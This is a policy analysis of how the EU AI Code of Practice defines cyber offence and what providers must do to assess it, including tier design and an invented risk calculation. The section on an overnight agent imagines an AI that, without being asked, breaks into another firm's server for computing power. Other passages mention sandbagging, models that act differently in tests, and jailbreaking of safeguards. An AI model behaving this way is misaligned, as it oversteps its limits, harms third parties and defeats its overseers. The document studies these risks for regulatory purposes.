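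The cyber item also differed, without explanation, from the item on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. That item refers to "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", or increasing the impact they achieve, which is a test of uplift, the added ability that a model gives an attacker. The cyber item had no such wording, although CDT Europe had raised marginal risk for both items. A signatory would have had to infer this test from the word "enable", or from the Act's requirement that a systemic risk be specific to high-impact capabilities.

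### What counted as a cyber-attack

The third draft's glossary also defined a cyberattack as "an unauthorised action against computer infrastructure" that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of what the infrastructure contains. These are the three classic aims of computer security. An attacker breaches confidentiality by reading secret data, integrity by altering data, and availability by locking the owner out.

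The word "unauthorised" excludes penetration testing, in which a company pays specialists to break into its own network, even if they use the same techniques as criminals.

The glossary's examples include malware, ransomware, network infiltration and phishing. They also include the "discovery and exploitation of cyber-vulnerabilities", which fits the definition less well, because somebody who finds a flaw in a copy of a program on their own computer has not acted against anyone else's infrastructure or compromised its content. The sensible reading is that discovery counts only when it is part of an unauthorised action.

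Including phishing makes the definition very broad, since almost any language model can write a convincing email, but the threshold in the description of cyber offence narrows it again.

### Where a risk becomes unacceptable

The drafts also changed how signatories would decide that a risk is too high. Signatories would use systemic risk tiers, which are levels that each signatory sets in advance in its Framework, its standing document on managing systemic risks.

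The second draft required providers to define tiers for every risk they identified, including at least one tier at which the risk would be unacceptable. Where possible, the tiers had to be on "a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories". The third draft made tiers mandatory only for the four selected risks. According to the chairs, stakeholders had pointed out that tiers might not suit other risks. The chairs also dropped the common scale because it contradicted signatories' freedom to define tiers differently.

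Tiers for cyber offence therefore remained mandatory, but a common way of measuring them was no longer in prospect. One company could define its unacceptable tier by the model's score on hacking tests and another by the expected cost of attacks, and the AI Office would have no simple way to compare the two.

Signatories still had to make the tiers measurable, justify each one and show how it related to a harmful outcome, for instance through a scenario. They also had to estimate when they would first develop a model with the capabilities that defined a tier, and explain how they would recognise an unacceptable risk independently of the tiers, so that a model just below the threshold would not automatically pass.

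The chairs gave a partial example of a tier for cyber offence, stressing that it illustrated only the structure and that they did not endorse its content. In the example, a model reaches the unacceptable tier if it can "completely automate cyberattacks" on the scale of a well-resourced, state-level organisation, at a cost "competitive with or below" that of human experts doing the same work. Before a model reaches this tier, the provider would need security that meets "SL4", the fourth of five levels defined by the US research organisation RAND for protecting a model from theft. The chairs added that such security did not yet exist.

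The example would set a very high boundary for cyber offence, because a model would have to meet all three conditions of full automation, state-level scale and competitive cost. A model that did 95 per cent of the work and left the rest to a skilled operator would not qualify, and neither would one that let a criminal gang attack ten times as many companies as before. Both could still enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks, so both would be within the definition of the risk.

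Under the cost condition, a model can reach the tier because computing prices fall, even if its capabilities stay the same. Suppose fifty experts, each costing €150,000 a year, could carry out a certain set of attacks in a year, for a total of €7.5 million. A model that needs €10 million of computing for the same attacks has not reached the tier. If computing prices halve, the attacks cost €5 million and the model reaches it. That makes sense for a measure of risk, since cheap attacks are more likely, but a provider could not rely on a single test before release.

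The example is also hard to reconcile with the rule that tiers must be measurable. States do not publish how many hacking operations they run or what those operations cost, so a provider would have to rely on estimates. The only safeguard mentioned is protection against theft, which would keep foreign agents from stealing the model but would not keep a paying customer from misusing it.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, soon published a sample Framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the draft's safety and security section. Cyber offence comes first among the sample's unacceptable risks.

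### Reactions to the shorter list

Stakeholders had until 30 March to comment, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The debate was now mostly about the three risks that remained alongside cyber offence and those that had become optional.

Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025) called cyber offence "by far the most concrete" of the four systemic risks. The company placed it among "the kind of systemic risks that can be measured and mitigated" and wrote that plausible scenarios could guide both tasks. Testing might be expensive for small developers at first, but in Hugging Face's experience, collaboration could make the cost manageable.

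Hugging Face had been less confident in December, when it questioned how the risk related to anything measurable in a model. It did not explain the change. The new wording may have helped, because it gave providers a type of attack to build scenarios around. Cyber offence also compared well with the other three risks on the list. Hugging Face saw no immediate biological risk from current models, found "harmful manipulation" too vague and considered loss of control closer to science fiction than a plausible hazard. It wanted at least to move these three to the optional list until the Code's first review, which the drafters proposed to hold after two years. Cyber offence would then have been the only risk that every signatory had to assess.

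Hugging Face had an interest in a shorter list because many of its users develop open models on small budgets. Its support for the cyber item is more significant because it meant accepting a burden on those developers.

Civil society groups objected when the March draft made some risks optional. Discrimination had been on the mandatory list in the December draft, but the March draft put it in Appendix 1.2, with privacy, child sexual abuse material and other matters "for potential consideration". A joint letter published by CDT (2025) called this a "radical change" that turned the investigation of risks into "an optional risk selection process". Providers still had to select an optional risk if they could reasonably foresee that their model would pose it and the risk was specific to high-impact capabilities.

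The division also affected critical infrastructure. Appendix 1.2 lists "risk to critical infrastructure" among the optional matters, while attacks on critical infrastructure come under cyber offence. A provider therefore had to assess the risk of a criminal using its model to shut down a power grid, but might never have had to consider the risk of an error in code the model wrote for the grid's operator causing the same blackout.

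## The final definition, clause by clause

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the Safety and Security chapter of 10 July 2025, define cyber offence in two sentences. They describe it as "Risks from enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" and add "including on critical systems (e.g. critical infrastructure)". The second sentence starts with "This includes" and gives two kinds of uplift:

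- lowering "the barriers to entry for malicious actors" to a significant degree, or
- "significantly increasing the potential impact achieved in offensive cyber operations".

It ends with four examples of how a model could do this: automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use and attack scaling.

### What changed after the third draft

All three drafts described the risk in terms of "offensive cyber capabilities". The final definition starts from the attacks a model might enable, so a high score on a hacking test is now evidence of the risk rather than part of its description. The two uplift tests are new. The four activities, which the March draft had made a required minimum, are examples again. The experts also deleted the glossary's definition of a cyberattack and moved cyber offence from first to third on the list.

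| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | hacking capabilities | hacking capabilities that could enable attacks | the same | enabling attacks |
| Kind of attack | any | large-scale, sophisticated | the same | the same |
| Uplift tests for cyber offence | none | none | none | lower barriers or greater impact |
| Uplift tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | none | lower barriers | lower barriers or greater impact | the same |
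| Activities listed for cyber offence | two examples | three examples | four, as a minimum | four examples |

The uplift tests probably came from the item on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the second draft, which the European Commission published in December 2024, that item covered "significantly lowering the barriers of entry for malicious actors". The cyber item in the same draft had no such test. The March draft added the impact test, but only to the weapons item. In July the experts included both tests in both items, in almost the same words.

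Two differences remain. The cyber item covers only large-scale and sophisticated attacks, while the weapons item covers attacks of any size. The weapons item also includes accidents, since its wording is "attacks or accidents".

### Rules for resolving doubt

Under recital (i) of the chapter, signatories interpret all its commitments in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. The recital describes this purposive interpretation as particularly important because AI develops so quickly. If the meaning of Appendix 1, which contains the definition, is in doubt, signatories also interpret it in good faith in light of the Act's definitions of risk (Article 3(2)) and systemic risk (Article 3(65)). They must follow any AI Office guidance on the Act as well.

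The glossary keeps the March draft's sense of "including", so attacks on critical systems and both uplift tests are part of the minimum that a signatory must cover. Although the tests are joined by "or", a signatory must consider both to rule out the risk, because either kind of uplift is enough for the risk to exist.

The other rules can conflict, because a purposive reading will often broaden the definition, while Article 3(65) can narrow it by limiting systemic risks to those specific to the most advanced capabilities. The experts favoured this limit and, in a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, asked the Commission to say clearly that the systemic-risk duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, questions how much the Act's concept can help, arguing that it turns systemic risk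 into a flexible but uncertain legal category. Article 3(65) gives a signatory little help with the meaning of "large-scale", for example, because its own terms, "significant impact" and "at scale", are no more precise.

Article 3(65) also cannot be used to remove cyber offence from the list for a particular model, because the four specified risks are what *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls a "mandatory floor".

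The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) suggests how lawyers might interpret the definition, although it covers another part of the chapter, Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. It combines the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the provision's purpose. It also applies the general EU law principles of proportionality and *effet utile* (a provision should have practical effect).

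The Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and which aims to have the Code applied consistently, could produce more specific guidance. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the Taskforce's third meeting discussed how companies identify scenarios for harmful manipulation. It would be useful to have the same discussion about cyber offence.

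### Enabling an attack

A model can enable an attack without carrying it out, for instance by explaining a flaw to someone who then exploits it. The attacker does not have to be the provider's customer, because the glossary defines use of a model as use "by the Signatory or other actors", which is broad enough to include someone who has stolen the weights.

Under the barrier test, a model can "enable" an attack that would have been possible without it, because lowering a barrier also helps people who could have overcome it with more effort. But the model must lower a barrier significantly, so saving an experienced hacker an hour is not enough.

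The second and third drafts referred to capabilities that "could enable" attacks. The final definition drops "could", which probably changes nothing, because Article 3(2) already defines risk in terms of probability.

The definition does not specify how indirect the help can be. Criminals also need ordinary software, such as a website for selling stolen data, and any good coding assistant helps them write it faster. If much weaker models give the same help, Article 3(65) suggests it does not count. It is less clear how to treat ordinary programming work that only the best models can do.

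### Large-scale, sophisticated attacks

The Code does not define either adjective. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), which presents a dashboard that grades companies' models on the Code's risks, paraphrases cyber offence as making possible attacks "previously too sophisticated or too large to mount", so either quality would be enough. But the Code puts both adjectives directly before one noun, which most naturally means that an attack needs both.

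Scale could mean the number of computers attacked, the number of people affected or the cost of the damage. The choice matters most when many people depend on one system. For example, an attack on a single payment processor might stop card sales in 200,000 shops. Article 3(65) supports measuring scale by an attack's effects, since it refers to the impact on the EU market and to harm to public safety, not to the number of machines.

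"Sophisticated" could describe either the attack or the attacker, but it is better to apply it to the attack. If an untrained user types one request and a model then finds an unknown flaw in a hospital's network, writes an exploit, disables the backups and locks the files, the attack is sophisticated even though the user is not. If the definition depended on the user's skill, it would cover fewer attacks as models did more of the work, which would defeat its purpose.

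The glossary contains a possible yardstick for sophistication, although the experts wrote it for the rules on protecting models from theft. It describes "non-state external threats" as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with major attack infrastructure already in place. An attack that would normally take such a team is surely sophisticated, but the entry does not work as a minimum because three very good hackers can also mount a sophisticated attack.

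What counts as sophisticated also changes over time. A technique that only a few experts have mastered today may be common among criminals in two years, partly because of AI. The Code does not set a date against which to judge sophistication, so a signatory that compared each new model only with the previous month's techniques could always find that little had changed.

The word "cyberattack" is also undefined, because the experts deleted their definition and Article 3 of the Act does not provide one. A related EU law, the 2019 sanctions regime against cyber-attacks, defines it as accessing information systems, interfering with systems or data, or intercepting data without authorisation. Under that definition, ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, would qualify because it interferes with data. A deceptive email that persuades somebody to make a bank transfer probably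 would not, because nobody has entered or disrupted a system. The March definition expressly listed phishing, so deleting that definition may have made the final one slightly narrower.

### Critical systems

Article 3(62) of the Act defines critical infrastructure by reference to a 2022 directive on critical entities. Under that directive, the term covers assets, facilities, networks and systems that are necessary for an essential service, such as electricity, drinking water or health care. The same definition applies in the Code, because the Code's glossary gives priority to definitions in Article 3.

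"Critical systems" has no definition, but it is broader than critical infrastructure, which is only an example of it. A login service that thousands of companies depend on might qualify even if no authority has classed it as critical infrastructure.

Grammatically, attacks on critical systems are a subset of large-scale, sophisticated attacks, so they have to meet the same threshold. Suppose somebody gets into the control panel of a waterworks by guessing that the password is "1234". The target is critical, and the effects may be large if the water stops, but the attack is not sophisticated. A purposive reading might extend "large-scale" to cover one waterworks, but it could hardly make guessing a password a sophisticated attack.

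### Lower barriers or greater impact

The barrier test is about who can carry out an attack. Barriers to entry include knowledge, time, money and access to the right people. Suppose that breaking into a bank's network used to take eight specialists three months, or 24 person-months, and that two people using a model can do it in one month. The labour required has fallen by more than 90 per cent, which almost anybody would call significant. Whether a fall from 24 person-months to 20 is significant is debatable, and the Code gives no figure. The saving in labour may also overstate how far the barrier has fallen. If the two people still have to be specialists, the attack takes less labour but is no easier for a beginner.

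The impact test measures how much damage an attack can do, even when the attackers were already capable of it. A gang that could extort ten companies a month may be able to extort 200 once a model handles the routine steps. Nobody new has gained the ability to attack, so the barrier test isn't met, but the potential impact has grown twentyfold. The word "potential" means that a signatory has to consider this increase even if no gang has yet attempted it.

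The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described the same two mechanisms six months earlier, attributing cyber risk to the way general-purpose AI "enables rapid and parallel operations at scale and lowers technical barriers". Yoshua Bengio led that report and was also one of the Code's chairs, so the experts knew the argument.

Neither test includes a baseline, so the definition does not specify whether to compare the model with a search engine, older models or rival models on sale the same day. Comparing it with those rivals would be a mistake. Suppose three companies release equally capable models in one week. Each could argue that attackers would get the same help from the other two, and all three would report no uplift, although attackers had gained a great deal that week. The best answer to this argument is purposive interpretation, which means reading the definition in light of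 its purpose, because choosing a baseline that hides the risk does not reduce it.

The cyber item also doesn't specify which activity the barrier test covers. In the weapons item, a comma makes clear that both the barrier test and the impact test apply to the design, acquisition and use of weapons. The cyber item lacks that comma, so "in offensive cyber operations" seems to apply only to the impact test. If the barrier test covered any kind of hacking, a model that taught teenagers to break into one another's game accounts would meet it. But "This includes" refers back to the previous sentence, on the risks of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, so the barriers must be barriers to attacks of that kind.

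### The four examples

The glossary does not define "e.g.", so the term has its ordinary meaning and the routes listed after it are only examples. A model can also present the risk in other ways, such as imitating an employee's voice on the phone to obtain a password or hiding an intruder's traces from a company's security staff.

The change also helps the signatory, which could now argue that operational use, compulsory in March, is only one possible route to uplift, and that its model gives uplift by another route or not at all. Leaving out operational use might be reasonable for a model without tools, but it would be hard to defend for a model that can use a command line, since the impact of an attack depends heavily on whether the model can run it.

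The word "through" also changes the role of the four activities. In the March wording, the risk "includes" automated vulnerability discovery, but in the final wording this activity is one way a model might lower barriers or increase impact. A model can therefore be very good at it without presenting the risk.

### The rest of Appendix 1

Hacking ability still appears in Appendix 1, but as a potential source of systemic risk. Appendix 1.3.1 lists "offensive cyber capabilities" first among the model capabilities in this category. Other potential sources include the ability to use tools, a tendency to act with little regard for the law, and guardrails that attackers can remove.

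One risk source in Appendix 1.3.3, the offence-defence balance, lies mostly outside the model. It includes the "number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors". Suppose a model is equally good at finding flaws in web browsers and in hospital scanners. The scanner flaws are more dangerous because browser makers can send a repair to most users within days, while a hospital may keep a scanner running on old software for ten years. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise notes that the harm from a cyber-attack depends on its target, which makes the pathway to harm less direct than for chemical or biological weapons.

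The Code does not specify how the sources combine to produce each risk. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), which examines whether benchmarks can show compliance with the EU rules, found no explicit mapping from the four risks to particular capabilities and tendencies, and had to develop its own. In that mapping, the pathway to cyber offence begins with knowledge of vulnerabilities and exploits, so a test of that knowledge measures only the start.

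Appendix 1.1 lists five broad types of risk, including risks to public security. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes Appendix 1 as a compromise between people who wanted to concentrate on extreme risks and people who wanted equal attention for others, such as risks to fundamental rights. The compromise gives providers a second way to identify risks related to cyber offence. The appendix includes "risks to critical sectors or infrastructure" among examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they compile a list of further possible risks. The March draft had listed such risks for "potential consideration". Under the final text, the provider's list can include the waterworks with the weak password, or a blackout caused by an error in AI-written code. The provider must then decide whether the risk meets the Act's three criteria.

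Appendix 1.2 lists characteristics that help providers recognise systemic risks. One is harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse, which now includes damage that takes "extraordinary effort, resources, or time" to repair. This wording suits cyber-attacks better than the second draft's did, since a hospital can usually rebuild its network but may need months to do so.

### Frauds, a power grid and a repair team

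If 50,000 people without technical skills used a model to write deceptive messages and copy the login pages of online shops, and each stole €300, they would take €15 million in total. This would probably not be cyber offence, even though the model made crime easier for beginners and the combined damage was large. The definition covers sophisticated attacks, and the model lowered barriers only to unsophisticated fraud. Older models can also write such messages, which counts against the risk being specific to the most advanced capabilities.

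The frauds do not clearly fall under another specified risk either. The third draft named "large-scale fraud" under harmful manipulation, but the final version omits it. The final version still covers deception that targets large populations, so a coordinated campaign might qualify. The frauds would fall under cyber offence if one group used the model to break into thousands of shops at once and take the payment data directly.

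Suppose an expert working alone, who already knows how to break into industrial networks, uses a model to understand an obscure control system and write code for it, then cuts off electricity to two million people for two days. The barrier test fits poorly because the attacker was already an expert. The impact test fits well if the expert could otherwise have caused only a brief local failure. Although one person attacks one target, the effects are large, the method is sophisticated and the target is critical infrastructure. Such an attack may be very unlikely, which lowers the risk under Article 3(2), but that definition also takes the severity of the harm into account. If the model had only saved the expert a week of reading, the harm would be just as severe, but the model would hardly have enabled the attack.

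A third user, a software company, runs the model on its own products. The model finds flaws and writes exploits to confirm them, and the company's engineers fix the flaws. This use involves two of the four example activities, but no attack and no malicious actor, so it is outside the definition. The March wording was less clear on this point because it listed the activities themselves as part of the risk.

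The provider of that model still has to assess cyber offence, because other people may use the same capabilities to attack. The drafts acknowledged that such capabilities also have beneficial uses, but the final chapter does not repeat this. Recital (f) comes closest by encouraging targeted methods that address risks "while maintaining beneficial capabilities". Its example is from biology, but a provider could apply the principle to hacking by giving verified security teams more access than anonymous users. The *International AI Safety Report* called reducing offensive capabilities without harming defence a "critical challenge".

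### An agent that attacks without being asked

Suppose a company tells an agent to process a large set of files overnight. The agent runs short of computing power and, without being asked to attack anything, finds a flaw in another firm's server, breaks in and uses that machine for the work.

Parts of the cyber definition fit this case. Running an exploit against a real server is operational use, and the impact test does not require a human attacker. "Enabling" fits less well, because the model has not helped anyone else to attack. The company is not a malicious actor, and the Code does not settle whether a model can be one. The first draft, which the European Commission published in November 2024, listed an "autonomous AI agent" among the actors that may drive a systemic risk, and the final glossary defines "insider threats" as including hostile operations by AI models. Both suggest that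 the experts did not think of attackers only as people. But they included accidents in the weapons item and left them out of the cyber item, which points the other way.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* reflects the same uncertainty. It classifies cyber offence as an intentional risk from misuse, but adds that AI agents could in theory carry out an attack without human involvement.

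The size of the attack is a more basic obstacle, because a break-in at one server is not large-scale, however it came about. If the agent copied itself to 10,000 servers and disrupted the services running on them, the attack would meet the threshold.

Loss of control has no such threshold. The Code defines it as the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists misalignment with human intent among the possible causes. Because of the "or", losing one of these abilities is enough. The company could have shut down the agent in the morning, but had not reliably directed it during the night. A single failure to follow instructions does not prove that people have lost that ability, and Article 3(65) still requires a significant impact. But the definition does at least describe what went wrong, and it does not require an attacker.

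The two risks can also occur together. The March draft stated that loss of control may result in "the realisation of other systemic risks". The final definition omits this, although Appendix 1.2 includes the potential to trigger other systemic risks among its characteristics. It is safer for a signatory to consider the overnight agent under both risks. An assessment under loss of control alone might test whether the model follows instructions but never measure how much damage its hacking skills could do. If the signatory considered only cyber offence, it might concentrate on screening out criminals, which would not have stopped this agent because its user was honest. Recital (c) limits the extra work, since signatories need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate to the risks.

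## What a signatory must assess about cyber offence

Every signatory must assess cyber offence before it places a model on the market. The Safety and Security chapter, by Samwald and colleagues, divides the work into identifying the risk, analysing it and deciding whether it is acceptable. During development, the signatory also runs quicker tests at trigger points it has set in advance, such as a certain amount of training computation. Depending on the results, it looks more closely or carries out the full assessment early.

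### From the fixed list to a scenario

Measure 2.1 requires a signatory to list possible risks, study their nature and sources, and determine which are systemic. Cyber offence is exempt from this selection because it is one of the four specified risks, which point (2) of the measure adds automatically.

Measure 2.2 then requires "appropriate" risk scenarios, without fixing their number or level of detail. One method is to define each scenario by its attacker, target and type of attack, as Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) do in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a report mainly by researchers at SaferAI in Paris. Their nine scenarios range from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

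Murray and colleagues drop combinations that seem unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. A signatory should be careful with that filter, because a better model may let beginners carry out attacks that are beyond them today, and lower barriers are one of the two kinds of uplift in the Code's definition. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty. If a type of attack has never happened, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it still gives zero.

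Under Measure 3.1, the signatory also gathers information that does not depend on the model, from sources such as incident databases, market analyses, forecasts and expert interviews. The choice of source can change the assessment a great deal. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares two figures for the damage from cybercrime. Victims reported losses of USD 16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti put worldwide damage at about USD 500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from USD 100 billion to USD 1 trillion, although their figure includes spending on defence. If a signatory starts from the reported losses, the same percentage increase in damage is about thirty times smaller in dollars.

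### Testing the model

Measure 3.2 requires model evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", which according to the glossary means going beyond best practice. Recital (a) allows a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk. The measure's examples include question sets, benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), red-teaming, simulations and human uplift studies, in which people do the same work with and without a model. Signatories must also do some open-ended testing to find abilities that nobody thought to look for.

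*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) distinguishes between two common types of test. Question sets measure what a model knows about security. In capture-the-flag tasks, the model must break into a prepared system and retrieve hidden text, which is better evidence of whether it could mount expert-level attacks. Neither measures how much a human attacker gains from the model (uplift). The Code does not require uplift studies, although its definition of cyber offence is largely about uplift.

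Appendix 3 sets quality standards for the tests in the full assessment. Results have to be accurate in the test setting (internal validity), a fair guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere (external validity), and reproducible. External validity is especially hard to show for cyber offence, because testers may not attack real systems in use, such as a hospital's. A signatory can support its claim to external validity by documenting how its test network differs from a real one.

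**Elicitation.** Evaluators must be at least as good at bringing out the model's skills as the misuse actors in the scenario. If the scenario involves a gang with experienced programmers and money for computing, evaluators must give the model good tools and long runs, and perhaps train it further, as the gang would. They must also test the model in the way customers will use it, and reduce the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them.

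The more a signatory relies on safeguards to call the risk acceptable, the more thoroughly it must test them. The tests must include attempts to defeat the safeguards, such as jailbreaking (wording requests so that the model drops its refusals) and fine-tuning (further training, here to remove the refusals). For example, a company that calls the risk acceptable only because its model refuses to attack hospitals must find out how easily a determined user can overcome that refusal.

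Evaluation teams need technical skill and knowledge of the risk. The Code suggests a doctorate or equivalent experience, a published evaluation method, or three years' work in the field. The team should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can find bugs that lower the scores. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of adequate time for most risks and methods.

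Independent external evaluators must also test the model unless it is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The signatory can also go without them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still could not appoint anyone qualified. It must then count the missing tests as additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

How much testing is enough depends partly on proportionality, a principle of EU law under which a measure must be suitable, necessary and not excessively burdensome. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, apply this principle to a scenario in which a malicious actor uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. Several of them work at the AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity.

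HonestCyberEval, BountyBench and CyberGym are three sets of tests for cyber offence. HonestCyberEval is cheap because it shows the model the section of code that contains the flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed in the real world, but success is only weak evidence of danger. BountyBench is closer to experts' working conditions but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers more flaws and gives more reliable statistics, but appears to cost the most. A regulator could require HonestCyberEval first and move to the others only if the signs of risk grow.

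This approach would save the provider of a weak model a lot of money. It is less useful for the leading models, which would pass the cheap test and need the expensive ones anyway.

### Relief for similarly safe models

Appendix 2 lets a signatory rely partly on the safety of an earlier model, called a safe reference model. The reference model must either have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result and had its Model Report submitted to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025. The signatory must also know the model well and have no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

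A new model counts as similarly safe or safer if it meets three conditions:

- The signatory foresees no materially different risk scenario for it.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or a minor gain that does not materially increase the risk.
- No known difference between the models, for example in tools or safeguards, would materially increase the risk.

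The signatory compares its model with the reference model separately for each risk. A smaller version of an existing model might qualify on cyber offence, while a version with extra training on security work probably would not, even if it were no better at manipulating people. If a model qualifies, the signatory does not have to use external evaluators before release or give outsiders free access afterwards. It still has to identify cyber offence as a risk and decide whether that risk is acceptable. If the reference model later loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or carry out the work it skipped.

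Benchmarks that are too easy undermine the comparison with a reference model, because two models that both score close to 100 per cent may differ a great deal on harder work. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that two models of spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, succeeded almost every time on AISI's longest tasks. A signatory that relies on equal scores should therefore use tests that the reference model often fails.

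### From test results to a decision

Measure 3.3 requires the signatory to model the risk, which means describing the steps from the model's abilities to the harm. Measure 3.4 then requires an estimate of how probable and how severe the harm is. The signatory can choose the format, and either a word such as "moderate" or a range of percentages and losses in euros can be enough. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that there is little specific guidance on presenting such estimates without hiding their uncertainty or reducing several possible routes to harm to one score.

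Classifying cyber offence as a specified risk matters most under Measure 4.1, where the signatory sets out what risk it will accept. For cyber offence, it must use measurable systemic risk tiers defined in terms of model capabilities. A tier can also include estimates of harm, but they cannot replace the capabilities. A signatory may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable, but only for risks that are not on the fixed list of specified risks.

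At least one tier must be above anything the model has reached. When a new model passes the highest tier, the company has to define another, so it must always describe a level of hacking ability that its models do not yet have. Unlike the second draft, the final text does not require any tier to be unacceptable in itself. A company could in principle respond to each new tier with stronger safeguards and never name a level at which it would stop, but it would still have to justify why its tiers keep the risk acceptable.

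The decision must include a safety margin in case the model improves after the tests, the tests missed something, or the safeguards fail. The Code does not specify the size of the margin.

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, it must act before going ahead, such as by adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model, and then repeat the assessment. Because the rule covers development as well as release, a signatory cannot put off the assessment until release.

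### Watching the model after release

Measure 3.5 requires monitoring for as long as the model is on the market. Several of the Code's examples suit cyber offence: watching software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of the model's use, offering rewards for reported flaws, and analysing logs in ways that protect users' privacy. Log analysis helps only while the model runs on computers whose operator keeps logs. Once people have downloaded the weights, the provider has to rely on public traces.

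The signatory must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version of its model, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. If the model is good at hacking, somebody who steals an evaluator's account could do harm with the less safeguarded version, so the Code lets the signatory choose fewer evaluators or impose stricter security for that version.

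Evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not disrupting the service, are protected against legal and technical retaliation. The signatory normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days, except in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. A newly discovered way to make the model write attack code could be such a case.

### An invented example

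All the numbers in this example are invented. A company has a new model, and one of its scenarios is about criminal groups that extort firms running computer systems for many hospitals at once. Its tiers for cyber offence are:

- **Tier 1:** the model solves most single-step hacking tasks.
- **Tier 2:** it takes over an undefended practice network in at least 20 per cent of runs.
- **Tier 3:** it takes over a practice network with active defenders in at least 20 per cent of runs.

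The model takes over the undefended network in 12 of 30 runs, or 40 per cent, and the defended one in 1 of 30, or about 3 per cent. It has therefore reached Tier 2 but not Tier 3. With only 30 runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the defended network extends to about 17 per cent. The company plans another test within three months, because a modest improvement could take the model into Tier 3.

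Next, it asks experts to estimate how the groups would do with and without the model, using the four factors in the risk models by Murray and colleagues: the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage.

| Per year (invented) | Without the model | With the model, no safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 15 |
| Attempts per group | 10 | 16 |
| Total attempts | 100 | 240 |
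| Attempts that succeed | 2% | 5% |
| Successful attacks | 2 | 12 |
| Average loss per attack | €40 million | €40 million |
| Expected loss | €80 million | €480 million |

The model adds ten successful attacks and €400 million in expected losses a year. Both kinds of uplift contribute, because five new groups start attacking and each group attacks and succeeds more often. The experts consider anything from 3 to 25 extra successful attacks a year plausible, with an average loss between €20 million and €80 million. Multiplying the low figures together and the high figures together gives a range of €60 million to €2 billion a year.

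Under the company's Framework, a Tier 2 model is acceptable only if the high estimate of extra losses stays below €150 million a year. The company's safety margin comes from using the high estimate instead of the central one.

| Form of release (invented) | Share of the extra risk that remains | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, no safeguards | 100% | €400 million | €2 billion |
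| Public, with safeguards | 25% | €100 million | €500 million |
| Verified security teams only | 5% | €20 million | €100 million |

Public release with safeguards would pass without the margin, since €100 million is below the limit, but only restricted access passes once the margin is included. The company therefore repeats the assessment for restricted access and then offers the model to verified security teams.

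The 25 per cent figure is the most doubtful. It comes from a test in which outside evaluators got past the safeguards in 10 of 40 attempts, but a criminal who fails can try again. If each attempt independently had a 25 per cent chance of success, someone who tried five times would have about a 76 per cent chance of getting through at least once. The central estimate for public release would then be about €305 million, and the model would fail even without the safety margin.

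### Quantitative models of cyber risk

The calculation above is easy given the numbers, and Murray and colleagues tried to obtain such numbers from real experts. An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), had argued that early estimates must rely heavily on expert judgement because many AI risks have few precedents.

The team divided each attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics. An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so the model multiplies the steps' probabilities of success. The team then estimated how each factor in the model would change if attackers had an AI that could solve certain tasks from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. It sampled thousands of random combinations of values from these estimates to get a range of annual losses for each scenario.

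Human experts estimated AI's effect for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small companies. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and the nine who took part gave estimates, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had an AI model play five invented experts, and a human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

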